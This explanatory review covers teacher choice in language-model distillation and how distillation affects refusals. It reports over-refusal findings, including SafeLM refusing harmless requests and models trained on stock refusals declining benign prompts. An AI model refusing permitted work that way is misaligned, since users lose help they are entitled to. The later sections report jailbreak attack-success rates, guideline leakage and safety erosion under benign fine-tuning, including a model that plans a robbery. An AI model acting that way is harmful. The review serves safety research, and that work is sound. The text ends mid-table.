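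In the comparison that included GPT-4, seven teachers answered 100,000 instructions from sources such as WildChat and UltraFeedback, and the Minitron model was the only student. It scored 16.15 with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, 12.05 with Qwen2.5-7B and 5.72 with GPT-4, the lowest of the seven. Xu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's shorter answers, since AI judges tend to favor long ones.

The win rates on AlpacaEval 2 suggest that the judge's bias toward long answers only partly explains why GPT-4's student did worse than the others. Correcting for length raised its win rate from 5.70% to 6.63%, but the students of the other six teachers all had corrected win rates of at least 9.5%. GPT-4's short answers may also have contained less for the student to learn.

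### The Compatibility-Adjusted Reward

Training a student on every candidate teacher's answers is expensive, so Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict the best teacher beforehand. Their Compatibility-Adjusted Reward (CAR) is

CAR = r / (1 + βL)

where r is the average score that a reward model gives to the teacher's answers, so it measures their quality. L is the base model's average loss on those answers before any fine-tuning, which is high when the base model finds them improbable. The constant β sets how heavily the loss counts, and the researchers set it to 3.

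Suppose that a large teacher's answers have an average reward of 12 and a loss of 0.8, while a smaller teacher's have a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5. Then

- the large teacher's CAR is 12 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 3.53
- the smaller teacher's CAR is 10 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 4.00

The smaller teacher ranks higher although its answers are worse, and the large teacher would need a reward of 13.6 to tie. The formula makes sense only for positive rewards, because with a negative r, a higher loss would improve the score.

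The researchers tested the measure by comparing its ranking of the teachers with the ranking they had found by training the students. Averaged over the five students, the rank correlation was 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings. Ranking the teachers by reward alone gave 0.871. Most of the improvement came from one student, Qwen2.5-3B, where the correlation rose from 0.746 to 0.811. For Llama-3.2-3B, it fell slightly. The base model's perplexity on the answers was a poor predictor by itself, with an average correlation of 0.43.

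For assistants, a good reward model predicts most of the ranking, and the student's familiarity with the text adds little. The reward model may predict so well partly because it and the GPT judges give high scores to the same features in an answer, whether or not those features help a student learn.

### Laws for the best teacher size

Most of the theory comes from token-level distillation, in which the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities. *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) derived a bound on the student's performance that first improves and then worsens as the teacher's capacity grows.

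Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, proposed a simple rule for finding the best point. They removed parts of GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, then trained each reduced model to match the original. The best teacher size T for a student of size S was

T ≈ 2.5 × S

The almost perfect straight-line fit (R² = 0.996) is less impressive than it looks, because the students came in fixed fractions of their teachers' sizes and the best fraction was always about 40%. Points chosen this way have to fall on a line with a slope of 1/0.4, or 2.5.

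The researchers then applied the rule to students with 3 billion parameters, for which it recommends a teacher of about 7 billion.

| Teacher | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 28.5 | 8.1 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 26.8 | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 26.9 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 31.7 | 10.4 | 18.5 |

Among the LLaMA2 teachers, the smallest was the best. However, each student began as a cut-down copy of its teacher, and reducing a model to 3 billion parameters destroys far more when starting from 70 billion than from 7 billion. The experiment cannot separate this damage from the effect of learning from a stronger model. The last row shows that size is not all that matters, since LLaMA3.1-8B is much stronger than LLaMA2-7B and was also the better teacher.

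Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, replaced size with ability. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and found that a teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss on ordinary text. Their law for the student's loss is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

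L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses. L₀ is the loss the student would reach if it trained on the same amount of ordinary text without a teacher. N is the student's size, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the experiments. Everything after the first L_T measures how far the student falls short of its teacher.

A better teacher lowers the first term but raises L_T^(−c₀), because a better teacher is harder to imitate. For a simplified example, let c₀ be 2 and hold the product of the last two factors at 2, so that L_S = L_T + 2/L_T². Then

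- a teacher with a loss of 2.0 gives a student with a loss of 2.50
- a teacher with a loss of 1.6 gives 2.38
- a teacher with a loss of 1.2 gives 2.59

Improving the teacher helps the student at first and then hurts it. The factor in square brackets changes how strongly the teacher affects the student, depending on which of the two is the better learner. Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the capacity gap as a difference in ability to learn, which includes both how much a model can represent and how well training can optimize it. The linear rule is a special case that holds when developers have divided each teacher's training budget optimally between size and data.

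Neither law transfers directly to assistants trained on text. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that the gap may matter less there because text carries much less information than a full set of probabilities. Xu and colleagues' results support this. Qwen2.5-72B was the best or second-best teacher for all five students, although it was 18 to 48 times their size.

### The 2026 dispute over reasoning data

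Two studies from 2026 reach apparently opposite conclusions about distilling reasoning. One of them, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026), tests whether the capacity gap, where a stronger teacher produces a worse student, should affect a developer's choice of teacher. It repeats mathematics experiments from *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), which had found such a gap, and adds each student's score before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, whichever teacher was used. The students were Qwen2.5 assistants that could already do mathematics, so the original comparison had mostly measured which teacher lowered their scores less.

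The earlier experiments had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This filter isolated the effect of how the teachers write, but it removed the main advantage of a strong teacher, that it solves more problems and so supplies more correct examples. Kajitsuka and colleagues dropped the filter and moved to 15 tasks from Big-Bench Hard on which teachers far outscored students.

Distillation consistently helped on 11 of these tasks when the teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters. On eight of the 11, the smaller teacher was better for the smallest students, but its advantage shrank or reversed as the students grew, as expected from the capacity gap. Only two of ten tasks showed this pattern when one teacher wrote short solutions and the other wrote long ones. When the teachers differed greatly in accuracy, the stronger one produced students that were at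 least as good.

That advantage came largely from supplying more correct examples. On two tasks, the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many, and its lead mostly disappeared when both teachers supplied the same number. Most results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, which gives a standard error of up to five points. When the researchers repeated four tasks three times each, no capacity gap appeared consistently across the runs.

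In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the problems fixed and changed only the solutions. They had their main student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, try each of 100,000 mathematics problems eight times, and kept one correct solution to each of the roughly 34,000 it solved. They then had GPT-5.2 repair these solutions or write new ones. The table shows each set's average score from a reward model, the student's perplexity on that set, and the student's average accuracy on five mathematics tests after two kinds of training.

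| Training solutions | Reward | Perplexity | Accuracy, dynamic fine-tuning | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.1% | 22.7% |
| The student's own, repaired by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| Reference solutions from the source dataset | 1.78 | 1.89 | 31.3% | 16.7% |
| New solutions by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 2.69 | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Repaired by GPT-5.2 in the student's style | 1.81 | 1.78 | 38.2% | Not reported |
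| Repaired by Qwen2.5-Math-72B in the student's style | 1.37 | 1.46 | 39.1% | Not reported |

With dynamic fine-tuning, data with higher reward produced lower student accuracy across the first four rows. GPT-5.2 tended to compress the student's loosely spaced steps into dense notation, to which the student assigned lower probability. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to fix errors but keep the student's style, accuracy rose from 34.1% to 38.2%. Because the student and the teacher stayed the same, this is good evidence that unfamiliar wording causes part of the problem. However, perplexity fell only from 1.85 to 1.78, so it does not capture everything that changed.

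The result also depends on the training method. Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student assigns to that token, so the student learns less from unfamiliar text. With ordinary fine-tuning, training on GPT-5.2's new solutions worked slightly better than training on the student's own. Even with dynamic fine-tuning, the student's own solutions beat the repaired ones by anywhere from 0.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the learning rate and batch size.

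The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Qian and colleagues used only problems the student could already solve, so GPT-5.2 could not contribute solutions to harder ones. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that such solutions account for most of what a stronger teacher adds. A strong teacher can thus be worth using for the problems only it can solve, even if a student learns no more from its solutions to easier problems than from a weaker model's.

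There is also some evidence that a student's size limits how closely it can imitate its teacher. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026), small students struggled to move closer to the teacher's way of answering, whether they trained on solutions to which they assigned high or low probability. A 7-billion-parameter student moved closer with both kinds of solutions.

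### What carries over to assistants

These mathematics and logic tests have fixed answers, so an AI judge's bias toward long or well-formatted text cannot explain the harm they measured. The advice to measure the student before distillation also applies to any assistant that starts from an already fine-tuned model.

A stronger teacher's advantage of producing more correct examples mostly does not carry over to requests such as a travel plan or a cover letter. Any teacher can answer these, and no program discards the wrong answers, so a stronger teacher contributes better answers rather than more of them.

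The benefit of familiar wording probably carries over only in part from mathematics to assistant behavior. A student model learning mathematics needs to get the right result, and its style hardly matters, but an assistant's style is part of what the developer wants to change. A base model may assign high probability to answering a question with more questions, so choosing the text most familiar to it could preserve habits that the training should remove. Familiarity is therefore more useful for choosing among good answers than for deciding which answers are good.

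### Choosing answers that fit the student

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, apply this idea by collecting good responses to each prompt from several models and keeping the one most probable under the base model. On programming, mathematics and logic problems, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5% after training on these responses, 38.8% after training on answers from Llama-3.1-405B alone, and 31.7% with three times as many randomly chosen responses.

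They also tested the method on assistant data, using about 350,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 collections that already had at least two responses each. Llama-3.1-8B did 3.5% better on average than the Tülu 3 model that the Allen Institute fine-tuned from the same base, and it used a third of the data and half as many passes. The tests covered programming, mathematics, knowledge and chat, so the benefit extends beyond reasoning.

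Other studies found that probability can be a poor basis for choosing solutions. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) found that, for a student with 32 billion parameters, choosing solutions by the likelihood of the whole text did worse than choosing at random. Scoring each step separately, with only a little preceding text as context, raised the average score from 63.2% to 72.6%.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, first trained Qwen2.5 students on problems that nine teachers had all solved correctly. The more accurate teachers did not consistently produce more accurate students. The researchers then estimated how large a change each answer would require in the student's parameters. Their cost for an answer is

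cost = (1 − λ) a²‖u‖² + λ a b (u · v)

where a and b are the student's average losses per token on the answer and the question. The vectors u and v average the student's internal representations of the answer's tokens and the question's tokens, and λ balances the two terms. The cost is high when the student finds the answer improbable and its tokens push the parameters in similar directions. In each round of training, the method picks an answer at random from the cheapest group for each question, trains the student, and calculates the costs again.

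Selecting for fit among responses from 30 teachers gave a 7-billion-parameter student an average of 60.3 on six tests, compared with 56.8 for the best rival method and 31.5 for selection by perplexity. For open-ended prompts, the researchers chose among ten responses by a single teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, selecting for fit beat the best rival by 0.4 points for the smallest student, 0.9 for the middle one and 5.9 for the 7-billion-parameter one, so the benefit was clear only for the largest student.

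Hu and colleagues' results for their smallest student, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, illustrate Kajitsuka and colleagues' warning. On GSM8K, it scored 45.0% with the new method and between 6.1% and 37.7% with seven other methods. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 41.4% for the same model before any distillation. Unless the two groups tested it very differently, seven of the eight methods made the student worse.

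Developers who only need to choose a teacher can often do so from a small sample of each candidate's answers. The method in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better* (2026) scored 200 solutions from each of six teachers, and the teachers it chose led to results close to those of the best one available. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) picks the teacher whose answers have the lowest loss over their first tokens, so developers don't have to generate complete solutions from every candidate.

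### Intermediate teachers and staged difficulty

Another remedy is to put a medium-sized model between the teacher and the student. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried this with a 5-billion-parameter model between LLaMA2-7B and their 3-billion-parameter student. The student scored slightly lower on all six tests, dropping from 28.5 to 27.7 on MMLU, for example. They did not try an intermediate model with the 70-billion-parameter teacher, where the gap was much wider.

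Cao and colleagues instead trained the student on a weaker teacher's solutions first and a stronger teacher's afterwards, much as Orca 2 was trained on ChatGPT's answers before GPT-4's. They also sorted the problems from easy to hard, either by the number of steps in a reference solution or by the student's loss. The weaker teacher then supplied the solutions for the easy half, and the stronger teacher supplied those for the hard half.

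A preliminary test weakly supports this division of labor. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on either the easiest or the hardest fifth of the GSM8K problems. On the easy problems, the 3-billion-parameter teacher produced the best student, with 44.0% accuracy compared with 43.2% for the 7-billion-parameter teacher's student. On the hard problems, the 7-billion-parameter teacher's student did better, with 42.4% compared with 42.0%. The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher produced the worst student on both sets because it made more mistakes.

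The full method gave clearer gains for the same student:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter teacher only | 44.9% |
| 7-billion-parameter teacher only | 44.6% |
| Problems from easy to hard, one teacher (best version) | 45.7% |
| Weaker teacher first, problems in random order | 46.0% |
| Both together | 48.5% |

Each distilled result averages three runs, with a standard deviation of about one point. Reversing the order of either the teachers or the problems brought accuracy back down to about 45%, so the gain depends on pairing the weaker teacher with easy problems and the stronger one with hard problems. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, the base model Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 55.5% after training with the full method and 51.8% with the better single teacher.

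The two single teachers produced almost equally good students in these experiments, so there was hardly a capacity gap to close. Staging seems to help even without much of a gap, at least in reasoning. Applying it to an assistant would require a way to rank open-ended requests by difficulty. The student's loss could be used for this, but it also rises when an answer is just written in an unfamiliar style.

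## How students learn to refuse from a teacher's answers

A well-matched teacher can make a student more helpful, but the student will not necessarily refuse what its teacher refuses. A student that starts as a base model has had no safety training, so it has to learn refusals mainly from the dataset. If a share f of the training examples are refusals of harmful requests, the fine-tuning loss splits into two parts:

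L = (1 − f) × L_other + f × L_refusal

where L_refusal is the average loss on the refusals and L_other is the average loss on everything else. When f is zero, only L_other remains, however cautious the teacher is.

### Why ordinary training data contain few refusals

Developers collect most instruction data to make a model helpful, and few of the prompts are harmful. Real users also seldom make harmful requests. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues report in *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) that annotators labeled 7.1% of 10,166 exchanges between users and Vicuna as toxic and 1.75% as attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

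Many refusals in instruction data are unrelated to harm. A model may decline because it should not comply, as when a request is illegal or would invade someone's privacy, or because it cannot, as when a user asks for an image or forgets to include the program that needs fixing. A student that has learned to decline drawing requests has not necessarily learned to decline requests for help with fraud. Some developers also removed refusals from their open datasets, which implies that a student's refusals come from the examples a developer keeps, not from the teacher's caution as such.

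Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested how models trained on different data respond to malicious instructions. LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca examples alone, responded unsafely to 44 of 50. Guanaco, trained on conversations from the volunteer project Open Assistant, gave 24 unsafe responses. Vicuna, whose training conversations included some of ChatGPT's refusals, declined to explain how to kill someone. MPT-7B-Chat often evaded harmful requests instead of refusing them, replying "I'm not sure what you're asking", a common phrase in its training data that it had copied.

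Base models refuse some requests before any fine-tuning. The blog post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. In a comment on the post, its author adds that Pythia-12B, whose training text predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests. Recent base models may have been trained on web text containing ChatGPT's refusals, but this cannot be the whole explanation.

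Some developers now deliberately include refusals in pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. This training can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two examples from SafeLM, a model pretrained for safety. The model refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, calling the style inappropriate, and to design a diaper advertisement because the product was for children.

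### Less toxic text and refusal

Gudibande and colleagues found that students trained to imitate ChatGPT wrote significantly less toxic text than their base models, and that toxicity fell further as the imitation data grew. They had the models continue sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000, and scored the continuations with an automatic service. They concluded that the students had learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does.

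The test gives only indirect evidence of refusal, because nobody in it asks the model for anything. The service detects features such as insults, threats and profanity. A polite, well-organized guide to tax fraud has none of these and would probably count as nontoxic. A model can also produce an insult when no one has made a harmful request. The students may have become less toxic just by adopting ChatGPT's measured tone, which they were good at copying.

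Bianchi and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked their models whether they agreed with hateful statements, then told them to write arguments for the same statements. Even the model trained without safety data usually disagreed with the statements, but it often wrote the arguments.

### Orca 2 and a model with safety training

Orca 2 had no separate safety training. Mitra and colleagues compared it with LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, which Meta had trained for safety with human feedback. One language model played a user who tried to draw out harmful or protected material, and another judged the responses. The table gives the share of cases that the judge counted as failures.

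| Test | Orca-2-13B | LLaMA-2-Chat-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Violent content | 13.47% | 0.17% |
| Hateful content | 2.26% | 0.83% |
| Sexual content | 0.60% | 0.00% |
| Leaked text of books | 21.85% | 15.49% |
| Jailbreak: adult content | 4.55% | 1.00% |
| Jailbreak: illegal persuasion | 7.58% | 6.00% |
| Jailbreak: leaked guidelines | 24.24% | 70.00% |

A jailbreak is an attempt to get past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak percentages are consistent with samples as small as 66 conversations for Orca 2 and 100 for LLaMA-2-Chat. If the samples were that small, the difference on adult content would be three cases versus one, which could easily be chance. The differences on violent content and leaked guidelines are much larger.

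Mitra and colleagues found that in the violent content, Orca 2 more often argued against a harmful position, while safety-trained models tended to decline to respond. The metric penalizes arguing and rewards declining, so some of the 13.47% consists of responses that oppose violence, although the researchers do not report how many. Arguing against violence may be better than refusing in a debate, but not when a user wants instructions for an attack.

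The result on leaked guidelines shows that training a model to decline violent requests does not necessarily make it keep its instructions confidential. LLaMA-2-Chat's caution also interfered with a test in which models choose the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers. It sometimes replied "I cannot fulfill your request" instead of choosing.

Orca 2 had low failure rates in several categories. Mitra and colleagues suggest that it learned some caution from the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained for safety, and that a content filter on the service that supplied those answers also helped. They did not test a student trained on unfiltered answers or on a less cautious teacher, so this remains a hypothesis.

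### Adding a few hundred safety demonstrations

Zephyr's developers left safety out of their study and expected suitable data for it to be harder to distill. Bianchi and colleagues had already made a small set of safety data with GPT-3.5. They took 2,000 questions from a collection of paid testers' attempts to make a model respond harmfully. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe response, usually a refusal. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide, and the response declined and offered help with something legal.

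The researchers mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 from Alpaca and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B. Harmfulness, scored by a model trained on human ratings, began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8% of the training data) were enough to reduce it substantially.

Adding safety examples hardly affected general helpfulness. With 2,000 of them, LLaMA-7B scored 77.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 77.2% without any. Its win rate on AlpacaEval stayed between 30% and 34%, with no clear trend.

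Safety training also made models over-cautious about harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues used 50 of these prompts from XSTest, a test for over-refusal. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples, or 9.1% of the data, gave over-cautious answers to more than half of them. General benchmarks contain few such prompts, so they can miss this problem.

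Models trained on the original questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on the same questions rewritten as instructions. A developer who wants a student to refuse both forms therefore needs to train it on both. The tests covered only direct requests, and Bianchi and colleagues expected skilled attackers to get past the models' refusals.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, later added the same kind of refusals to much smaller datasets. They started with 1,000 examples from Alpaca, LIMA or Dolly, which has human-written answers. Each cell in the table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average refusal rate on four sets of harmful requests, then its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts.

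| Refusals added | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% / 9% | 22% / 6% | 26% / 6% |
| 100 | 82% / 22% | 87% / 17% | 72% / 12% |
| 200 | 88% / 25% | 91% / 16% | 80% / 14% |
| 500 | 91% / 34% | 92% / 19% | 77% / 13% |

With Alpaca, the first 100 refusals raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by 44 points and on harmless ones by 13. The next 400 raised them by 9 and 12 points. In this experiment, over-refusal therefore rose from the first refusals onward, while the added safety benefit shrank. With Dolly, the student refused just as many harmful requests but far fewer harmless ones, so the rest of the data also affects the balance between safety and over-refusal.

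*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a rule of thumb, citing Bianchi and colleagues, that refusals making up about 5% of the data are often enough for safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. But in An and colleagues' experiments, 100 refusals made up 9.1% of the data, and the student still complied with 13% to 28% of harmful requests. The share of refusals alone doesn't predict over-refusal either. At the same 9.1%, Bianchi and colleagues found over-cautious answers to more than half of the harmless prompts, while An and colleagues found that the student refused 12% to 22%. The two groups used different base models, amounts of data and definitions. An and colleagues counted an answer as compliant if it made any attempt to help, even after a warning.

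### Why so few examples are enough

A few hundred examples cannot cover every kind of harmful request, so the student must already be able to recognize many of them. An and colleagues tested this by training students on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca responses and 500 refusals, all without their prompts. Because the refusals included reasons, the students could still learn what kinds of thing an assistant objects to.

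Gemma-2-9B trained only on responses, with refusals added, refused 88% of harmful requests, close to the 92% for a copy also trained on the prompts. Without the added refusals, it refused 42%. The 46-point gain cannot have come from matching new requests to training prompts, because the training data contained none. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities from pretraining.

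The match was worse for other base models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 62% without the prompts and 91% with them, and the smaller Gemma-2-2B refused 45% without them and 90% with them. These students refused much more often when they saw which requests draw a refusal.

### How the wording of refusals causes over-refusal

Teachers tend to open refusals with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether these phrases cause over-refusal. They combined 1,024 Alpaca examples with 256 from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data. A larger model rewrote the safety responses in several ways but left the requests unchanged.

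In one version of the training data, each response began with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, while another version kept only the reasons. When asked about blowing up a house, a student trained on the reasons alone wrote that doing so was illegal and dangerous but did not include an explicit refusal. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied after training on each version. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, while XSTest's safe prompts and OKTest contain harmless ones that look harmful.

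| Safety responses | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest, safe prompts | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Dropping the stock refusal raised compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 39% to 71%, while compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests stayed at 2%. But compliance with MaliciousInstruct's harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%. On four tests that included jailbreaks, the two versions complied with an average of 21% and 20% of harmful requests. These over-refusal rates look worse than An and colleagues' partly because Kim and Kim did not count partial refusals or overly cautious answers as compliance.

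Starting every safety response with the same few words does harm, probably because a student can lower its training loss on those words by linking them to any feature that the harmful prompts share, including single words such as "kill" or "shoot". Once the student has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", a refusal is by far the most likely continuation, even if the question was about shooting photographs.

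Further tests support this explanation. Starting the reasons with "Thank you for asking!" lowered compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 71% to 44%, although the phrase is not a refusal. Rotating among 15 refusals gave 55% compliance, higher than with one fixed refusal but lower than with none. Kim and Kim also added a stock refusal only to responses to prompts containing a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%, but stayed about the same for questions about drugs, killing or stealing.

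Developers can also weaken the link between particular words and refusals by adding harmless prompts that contain those words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes finding the phrases in harmful training prompts that set off refusals, then writing 248 harmless examples around them. These examples gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. Most Alpaca instructions don't resemble harmful requests, so they cannot teach a student that "kill" is acceptable in a question about weeds.

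Without such examples, intensive refusal training can nearly eliminate a model's unsafe responses but make it much less useful. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Qwen3-8B was trained on its own refusals of harmful political requests. Its average rate of unsafe responses fell from 26% to 0.1%, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Qwen3-8B was already an assistant, so a base model might respond differently to this training.

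## How distillation weakens refusals a student already had

Many students start as small assistants that already refuse harmful requests, not as base models. Distillation can weaken those refusals, and training data without refusals does nothing to preserve them.

### Why harmless examples erode refusals

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained 138 versions of eight assistants on harmless data. Most runs used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to give instructions for robbing a bank. After 200 updates on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began planning the robbery. A version given the same amount of training on GSM8K's math problems still refused.

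Across seven of the assistants, training on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 LoRA runs. Training on Dolly did so in 18 of 21 runs, and training on a set of programming instructions did so in 15. People wrote Dolly's answers, so fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without a teacher. Math problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, perhaps because they look less like harmful requests than general instructions do. Developers of assistants usually distill on general instructions, the kind of data that weakened refusals most.

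A model that complies may have stopped separating harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still separate them and refuse less often. To find out which, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to each original assistant. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions and measured the separation

d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless ones) / standard deviation of the scores

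At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned model kept at least 97% of the original separation. At the last token before the answer, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, and the others kept 87%. The models with weakened refusals therefore still represented harm at the end of the request, but much more weakly just before the answer. A probe shows what a model's internal state contains, but not whether the model uses it.

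Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, add causal evidence. They copied internal states between a safe model and its fine-tuned version, and found that the final layer had the most control over whether the model refused. They also tracked the margin at the start of the answer:

m = highest score of any refusing word − highest score of any complying word

If a reply could open only with a refusing word or a complying word, the probability of refusing would be the logistic function of the margin m, which is the refusing word's score minus the complying word's score. At a margin of 2, the model would refuse 88% of the time. If training raised the complying word's score by 4, the margin would become −2 and the refusal rate would drop to 12%, even though the refusing word's score had not changed. Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern after training on 100 Alpaca examples.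 The refusal signal still rose through the layers, but the compliance signal rose higher.

In experiments, training on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%. In a comparable test, accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a developer who checks only general benchmarks could miss the loss of safety.

### Training on a teacher's safe responses

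Adding refusals to the training data does not always preserve a student's existing refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages. They used these responses to train three assistants that already had safety training, then tested them on 3,150 other harmful prompts. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were safe, unsafe or invalid. The table gives the attack success rates. The last column shows the results of training only on responses that another model had classified as simple refusals.

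| Student | Before distillation | All responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

The teacher's rate was 3.1%, so Gemma became much less safe by learning from a model safer than itself. Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen. Llama's rate ranged from 11.7% to 13.9% across four runs, which is not a significant change, but in three of them it gave fewer safe answers and more incoherent or irrelevant ones.

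Part of the increase in Qwen's unsafe answers came from better language skills. Before distillation, 87% of its answers in Swahili were invalid. After distillation, more of them made sense, and more were unsafe.

The damage also occurred in a larger student and without LoRA. The rate rose from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B, and it was 19.8% for Gemma-2-2B when all its weights were trained. All three main students also scored 4.6 to 7.8 points lower on GSM8K.

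### Boundary responses

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to what they call boundary responses, which are technically safe but discuss a sensitive subject in depth. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and employment, then explained why these could not be separated from the regime's crimes. The distilled Gemma also condemned the regime, but then listed themes in Hitler's ideology that had appealed to Germans.

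A classifier model labeled 33.1% of o1-mini's responses as boundary cases and 57.2% as simple refusals. A student may learn from boundary cases to answer dangerous questions at length without learning where its teacher would stop. If the student previously refused such prompts outright, matching the teacher also makes it less strict.

Training only on simple refusals made Qwen and Llama safer than before distillation and removed more than half of Gemma's increase, but the GSM8K losses remained. The improvement in safety may not come entirely from removing boundary responses. The filter also discarded the remaining 9.7% of responses, which included invalid answers and any that complied with a harmful request, and it cut the dataset by 43%.

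Zhang and colleagues also suggest that distillation amplified o1-mini's own weaknesses and made the students forget earlier training. They did not test these explanations separately. (A compromised teacher can also pass on hidden traits through harmless-looking data, which is a different problem.)

Zhang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, a known risk of training on stock refusals.

### Chat formatting and the loss of safety

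The way a developer formats the training prompts also matters. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger assistants into smaller ones from the same families, using 11,435 harmless Dolly examples. Their loss gave equal weight to the text and the teacher's token probabilities:

L = ½ L_text + ½ KL(q ‖ p)

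L_text is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on Dolly's human-written answers, q is the teacher's distribution and p is the student's. One version of the data used each model's chat format, which has special markers for the user's and assistant's turns, and the other used plain text with the headings "Instruction" and "Response". The researchers tested every student in the chat format on two collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench.

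| Student | Test | Before | Plain format | Chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
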